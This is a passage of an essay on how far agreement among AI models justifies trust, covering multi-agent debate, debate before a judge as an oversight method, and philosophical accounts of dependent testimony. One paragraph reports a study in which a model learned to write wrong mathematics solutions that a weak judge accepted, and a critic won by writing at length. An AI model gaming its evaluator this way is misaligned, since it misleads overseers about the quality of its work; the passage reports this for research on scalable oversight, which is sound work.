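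Larger models may benefit more from debate. On legal questions, *L-MAD* (2026) found that debating until all members agreed generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters. For models with 8 billion, voting was significantly better, because members forced to agree often adopted the first or most popular line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed. Other studies found smaller differences. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a system that lets different models debate, scored 54.0% on difficult science questions, compared with 52.5% for a simple majority vote, a difference of three questions if the test had the usual 198. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate only slightly ahead on average, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

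The martingale theorem holds only for members that behave as it assumes, so these mixed results don't refute it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the majority vote if members instead infer a hidden idea behind one another's responses.

### How a group can talk itself into a false belief

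Interaction can also lead members to give up correct answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of seven models discuss scientific claims. The instructions gave some members a true belief about the general topic and the others a false one. In panels made up of copies of one model, members in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of the uniform panels fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%.

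Members can move towards a false answer even when no majority favours it. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), eight models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters estimated the probability that a claim was true, were shown another opinion, and then revised their estimates. Across 73,080 measurements, the revised estimate often fell outside the range between the model's first estimate and the other opinion. A model might start at 50%, be shown 65% and move to 80%, or it might move away from the other opinion.

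If such exchanges tend to raise a group's average confidence in a claim, the increases add up. At 5 percentage points per round, a group that starts at 30% will be certain after 14 rounds, whether or not the claim is true. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an exchange raised the average by 23 points for true claims and 25 points for false ones, so the model was simply inclined to agree. With Llama-3.1-8B, an exchange raised the average by 19 points for true claims and lowered it by 9 points for false ones.

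Dhayalkar then let groups of twelve talk for eight rounds, and used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000. With four of the eight models, the groups came to accept false claims, and with the other four they rejected them. Qwen2.5-7B's groups of twelve ended at 73% confidence in false claims and Llama's at 14%. Changing who talked to whom moved the final confidence by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

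These groups show the danger of treating agreement as evidence, but they are weaker evidence about debates with real arguments, because their messages came from fixed templates and couldn't include reasons specific to the claim. The groups of twelve also discussed only two false claims. Across all fifteen false claims tested, Qwen2.5-7B drifted slightly downwards on average, so a model's average drift doesn't reliably predict what its groups will conclude about a particular claim.

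### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI debaters, each aiming only to win, give their answers and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers' proposal depends on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested for each kind of question.

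One of their examples shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, only one number is left in the range, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice can't defend a false total against an opponent who always finds the wrong half, so her best strategy is to give the right total.

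Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory. A judge limited to a polynomial amount of computation can use perfectly played debates to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which is unrealistic, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computation.

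People are less dependable than these idealised judges. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may believe what they want to hear, or fail to follow a long technical dispute. A debate that follows a single line of argument may also work poorly for questions whose answers depend on adding up many weak pieces of evidence.

### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

Experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but helped much less when the judge could see everything. This suggests that the debaters were often supplying missing evidence rather than improving the judge's reasoning.

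In their own experiments the judge saw the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual puzzle. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this with letting the proposer argue alone. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge worked through its own check.

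| Debater and judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked: proposer alone, then with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. The two conditions always occurred together, so we can't tell from five pairs which matters more. Further rounds of argument made almost no difference,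 because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific topics, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defending opposite statements. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only about 8 points better than guessing between two options. Accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when participants questioned a single AI expert who defended one side. When AI models judged the debates without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

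Weak judges may do better when advisers collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together. With the weakest judge, collaboration did 6.3% better than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### The judge, the debaters and the rules

In the prime-number debate, the verdict's justification seems to depend partly on the debaters' abilities, even when the judge never makes a mistake. The rules reduce a huge calculation to a step that almost anyone can check. But while a proof checker can reject a bad proof without help, this judge finds Alice's error only if Bob leads the judge to it. If Bob picks the wrong half at any point, a false total can pass every check.

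The rules of a debate also affect how well it works. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding solutions that a weaker judge accepted. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But this worked only because the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers.

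Goldman's proportion principle doesn't help when debaters are assigned sides. If one must argue for yes and the other for no, exactly one of them supports the verdict whatever the judge decides, so every verdict has the same support. A debater who argues only to win also may not believe its own side. The final-step view is little better, because the judge's accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment depended on what the debaters had learned and how much they could write, even though the judge never changed. As with the hearsay rule, we can assess a word limit only by checking whether debates that follow it reach the truth more often.

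On the evidence view, a judge that accepts a critic's objection on trust differs from one that checks it. The first judge relies on testimony, so on Goldberg's account its verdict is only as reliable as the critic. But if the critic names an input on which a program fails, and the judge works out the result for itself, the judge has its own evidence that the program is wrong, and the critic's reliability no longer matters.

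This works much better for rejecting answers than for accepting them. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs that gained from debate, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the judges' overall scores stayed within 3 points of the critic's, even though the judges checked its claims. When a critic finds no fault, the judge has no counterexample to test and can only rely on the critic having looked carefully.

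## What a user may conclude from an ensemble's verdict

A radiologist who receives the verdict "fracture" from an ensemble usually doesn't know how often each model is right, or whether the models tend to make the same mistakes. The verdict may still be excellent, but she has to decide how far to trust it on the evidence she has. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses this problem for a layperson who hears experts disagree. He sets aside whether the experts' own beliefs are justified, because the listener "cannot appeal to any inaccessible justification lodged in the heads of the speakers".

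### When another voice adds weight

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but anyone who has already heard him learns nothing more from hearing them.

He explains this with probabilities. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim H. Learning that X believes H multiplies the odds of H by a ratio, which is how probable X's belief is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. Learning that Y believes it too multiplies the odds again, by

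P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Y's agreement adds weight to X's belief only if Y is more likely to share the belief when it is true than when it is false. A blind follower shares it with probability 1 in both cases, so the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds that the belief is true. The odds also don't change if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as the figure is 80% whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

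Suppose two models each judge correctly 70% of the time whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and a fracture is initially as likely as not. One yes makes a fracture 70% probable. If the models err independently, a second yes multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and raises the probability to 84.5%. But if the models share a single answer on half of all X-rays and err independently on the rest, the second model repeats the first's correct answers 85% of the time and its wrong answers 65% of the time. The second yes then multiplies the odds by only 1.31, and the probability rises to 75.3%.

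According to Goldman, a second person's agreement can add weight to the first person's belief in two ways. The second person might reach the belief separately, like a second eyewitness, or might listen to the first person's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and find that they fail. A model that has read another model's answer can therefore still add weight, provided it would have rejected some of that model's wrong answers.

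The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who knows nothing about how the experts are connected may presume there is no connection until she learns otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field have very often learned from the same third party. Goldman's answer is clearly better for language models, since researchers have repeatedly measured errors that models share.

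### Whether copied opinions can count

Lackey rejects the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, which Chad copied from Beth. If Chad checked Beth's answer first, or at least made sure that she was good at logic, his agreement gives the cheat some further evidence. If he copied blindly, Lackey accepts that his answer adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality, which means that he is no longer Beth's equal as a thinker.

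Opinions can also depend only partly on a common source. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, an overview of the debate by Alves and Posselt, describes two experts who separately accept a claim after reading the same new book. Lackey counts both opinions, because each expert also draws on her own knowledge of the field.

Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies or is irrational. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from the way it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should be undecided, because the millions have only applied one method many times. Likewise, if a model always gives the same answer to the same X-ray, running it a million times provides no more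 evidence than running it once.

On Barnett's account, Chad's opinion depends completely on Beth's if knowing hers would let us predict his with certainty. That explains the chicken case, but Barnett has to treat some other cases separately. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. We can't predict his answer with certainty, yet it gives no further evidence to anyone who has seen Beth's. Goldman's ratio covers this case without any addition, because Chad agrees with Beth five times out of six whether she is right or wrong.

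The ratio also supports most of Lackey's position. If a second model corrects half of the first model's mistakes and never changes a right answer to a wrong one, it agrees with every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Its agreement then doubles the odds that the answer is right, which raises the probability from 70% to 82.4%, almost as much as an independent opinion would.

David Coady (2006) makes a different objection in *When experts disagree*. He argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. In a later book, Coady appeals to "meta-expertise", the ability to recognise who the experts are. Alexandra (2014) reviews that book in *What to Believe Now* and uses climate science to explain the idea. Even if most climate scientists had simply accepted the findings of a few colleagues, their choice of colleagues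 would be evidence, because they are good judges of whom to believe in their field. Alexandra finds this persuasive.

Coady is right that such endorsements can count, but only up to a limit. Suppose the radiologist thinks a model is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 50% of the time. If it reports a fracture, the probability of one is 70%. She then learns that the model is in use at another hospital, which adopts 80% of the good models it considers and 20% of the poor ones. The probability rises to 82%, although nobody has looked at the X-ray again. It could not rise above 90% however many hospitals adopted the model, because their adoption is only evidence that the model is good. To exceed 90%, she needs another reading of the X-ray.

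### What unanimity is worth

Kohli's nine models were each right on about 68% of the MNLI questions. If they had erred independently, all nine would have been right on 0.68⁹ = 3.1% of questions and all nine wrong on 0.32⁹ = 0.0035%. A unanimous verdict would then have been right at least 99.9% of the time. In Kohli's more detailed simulation, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts were wrong.

The models agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Independent models would have agreed unanimously on only about 31 questions, but their agreement would have been much stronger evidence that the answer was right.

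Two independent models that are each right 68% of the time, and that choose evenly between the two wrong labels when they err, would both be right on 46.2% of questions and both choose the same wrong label on 5.1%. When they agreed, they would be right 90.0% of the time. Nine matching answers from the real models were therefore about as informative as two matching answers from independent ones.

Unanimity is still informative. A user who sees only the verdict can reasonably be 72% confident in it, since that is the majority's overall accuracy. A user who also sees the votes can raise her confidence to 91% if the models were unanimous, or lower it to 63.1% if at least one dissented. Some of the 29 unanimous errors may reflect doubtful human labels rather than mistakes by the models. These figures apply to Kohli's nine models on questions like these, and a different nine could do better or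 worse.

### When repeated answers are a sign of accuracy

Many ensembles consist of one model sampled many times. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (*Sample, Align, Synthesize*, 2025) treat such samples as the testimony of several speakers. They asked models for five short biographies of the same person and kept the statements that appeared in enough of them. On two tests of this kind, the combined text was up to 31% more factually precise than an average response. This improvement makes sense if a model invents different details each time. A made-up date of birth is then less likely than a real one to appear in a second sample, so Goldman's condition holds even though every sample comes from the same model.

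Trusting an answer because a model repeats it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines how often this happens, using 265,000 answers that 53 students collected for a course. The students sampled three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, 50 times on each question. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and others from AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Agreement is the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. The table gives results for the science questions.

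| Model | Average agreement | Verdict right | Results with at least 80% agreement | Verdict right when agreement was at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, answering directly | 80% | 52% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 79% | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 52% |

Agreement correlated with accuracy in every comparison, but never strongly. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if more agreement always meant a better chance of being right, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model's answers matched one another most often, but their agreement was the least informative. A user who learned that at least 80% of them matched could raise her confidence in the verdict only from 48% to 52%. Small checks on three Claude models gave similar results. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong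 on 36% of those, while the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

Rewording the prompt would not have exposed many of these errors. The students wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the science questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried it. (Ding notes that a few questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.) Changing the order of the options is more revealing. When Ding did this with 48 questions, the mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the test was too small to measure the drop precisely. The same answer won under every order on only 35% of the questions, so some of the agreement was evidently on an option's letter rather than its content. A user can run this check without knowing any correct answers.

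For GPT-4.1 mini, agreement was a better guide on AIME, where the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59. One likely reason is that wrong answers on AIME can be spread across about a thousand numbers instead of three options.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to study why wrong answers agree. One possible explanation is that a model tends towards a particular wrong answer to each question and otherwise samples independently. To test this, they estimated that answer from other students' runs on the same question and simulated independent votes. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement behind GPT-4.1's wrong verdicts on the science questions and 59–78% on AIME. For five open models that they tested themselves, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

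If that is right, drawing more samples shows the user which answer the model tends to give, but not whether that answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time will give it about 40 times in 50 samples and about 4,000 times in 5,000. The larger sample looks far more impressive but gives the user hardly any more information. Ding did find that agreement is useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped at a consensus used 60% fewer samples and made no more errors.

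### When climate models agree

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because their models share assumptions, data and sometimes computer code. In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) asks when agreement among models means that a prediction is probably true. One sufficient condition is that at least one of the models is probably right about the prediction. Evidence for this could come from the past performance of the whole set of models, or from the way scientists chose them, if the set covers the plausible possibilities. Agreement can also justify more confidence in a prediction if the models are considerably more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. This is Goldman's condition applied to the whole group.

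Parker concluded that the climate models of the time did not clearly meet such conditions for interesting predictions about the future. These arguments from agreement therefore could not establish the predictions, though the predictions could still be true and have support.

It is easy to misapply the condition that at least one model is probably right. At least one of Kohli's models was right on 94.9% of the MNLI questions, but unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The gap is far wider for fifteen models that guess at random among four options. At least one will nearly always be right, but on the rare occasions when all fifteen agree, they are right only 25% of the time. Once the models all agree, "at least one of them is right" means the same as "the verdict is right", so the evidence for it has to concern either questions on which they agree or the ways they could all be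 wrong together. A radiologist would have more reason to trust three agreeing models if they were trained on X-rays from different hospitals to guard against a fault in any one hospital's labels.

### Records and agreement as grounds for trust

Goldman thought that a track record might be the best evidence a layperson can get. Many of an expert's answers become easy to check later, even for people who aren't experts. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a later scan or an operation can settle whether a bone was broken. A hospital can then compare the ensemble's verdicts with the outcomes without understanding how any of the models work.

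If an ensemble has answered 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%, since a system with a 1% error rate would do this only about 5% of the time. This record accounts for shared errors and faults in the final step, because every wrong verdict counts as a mistake, whatever caused it.

An ensemble's track record can mislead when the mix of questions changes. If an ensemble is right on 96% of adults' X-rays and 60% of children's, its accuracy drops from 94.2% to 78% when the share of children rises from 5% to 50%. A user could predict this drop from separate figures for adults and children, but not from a single overall figure. Neither would help with a kind of X-ray that the ensemble had never been given.

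A user might instead have a record for each model, but she can infer little about the verdict from these records alone. If three models are each right 70% of the time, their majority could be right anywhere from 55% to 100% of the time, depending on how their errors overlap. She also needs evidence about the overlap, which is hard to get. In the chemical study by Tunctürk and colleagues, 267 usable calls were not enough to show whether the two weaker models' errors were related. The two models never failed on the same run, although about three shared failures would be expected if their errors were independent. But one model's failures all came from one substance and the other's from three, and with seven substances in that part of the test, there was a 4/7 chance of no overlap even if the errors were unrelated.

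Records of the individual models are most useful when a developer replaces one model or the mix of questions shifts. The ensemble's overall record then goes out of date, but Tunctürk and colleagues' calculation can be rerun with new figures. The new result is only as reliable as the assumption about how the new model's errors overlap with the others'.

A user who has only the votes can use methods that estimate each model's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. But these methods have to assume something about shared errors, and votes alone can't show whether the assumption is true. For example, suppose two ensembles answer yes-or-no questions for which "yes" is correct half the time. One consists of three independent models that are each right 70% of the time. The other consists of three models that answer by fair coin toss, sharing a single toss on 16% of questions and tossing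 separately on the rest.

| Pattern of votes | Three independent 70% models | Three coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| All no | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Two yes, one no | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| One yes, two no | 31.5% | 31.5% |

The two ensembles produce identical voting patterns, even if we also record which model dissents. Someone who sees only the votes couldn't tell the ensemble that is right 78.4% of the time from the one that is right half the time, even after a million questions. She could infer that the models are reliable if she knew they were independent, or that they share errors if she knew they were unreliable. But she can't infer both how reliable they are and whether they share errors from the votes alone without circular reasoning.

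A user can tell the good ensemble from the coin-tossers by testing them on questions whose answers she already knows. On 50 such questions, the good ensemble would be right about 39 times and the coin-tossers about 25 times, a difference too large to put down to chance. It can also help to know how the models work, for example that two of them are copies.

Users also can't rely on the level of agreement to show that accuracy has fallen when the questions change. If new X-rays cause the models to make different errors, they will disagree more often, and an attentive user may notice. But if a new scanner produces a shadow that all of them mistake for a fracture, they will agree more often while their accuracy falls.

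### Monitoring the group instead of its members

Some philosophers think a listener needs no record. Goldman discusses Tyler Burge's principle that a person may accept what she is told unless she has stronger reasons not to. Goldman doesn't reject this principle outright, but he shows how quickly a listener can lose this justification. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear someone describe the passing traffic. You may be justified in believing him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

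Tollefsen (2007), in *Group testimony*, argues that this kind of default trust does not extend to groups, so a listener needs reasons to trust what a group tells her. She can get these reasons from background knowledge and by monitoring how competent and trustworthy the group is as a whole, without evidence about each member. Most people judge a weather service by how often its forecasts come true, without knowing who its forecasters are.

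This suits AI ensembles well, because a record of the whole ensemble supports a firmer conclusion than separate records of its members. It also means that a radiologist can reasonably trust a verdict even if no single model behind it deserves her trust. However, the record applies only to the group of models that produced it, and an ensemble can change without its users noticing. When a server error left only two models to decide in the chemical study, a user would still have seen an ordinary verdict. If she kept checking the results, she would eventually notice if a changed ensemble had become less reliable, but only after it had given her some wrong answers. She needs to know whether the ensemble that answered her is the same one the record describes, but not how good each model is.
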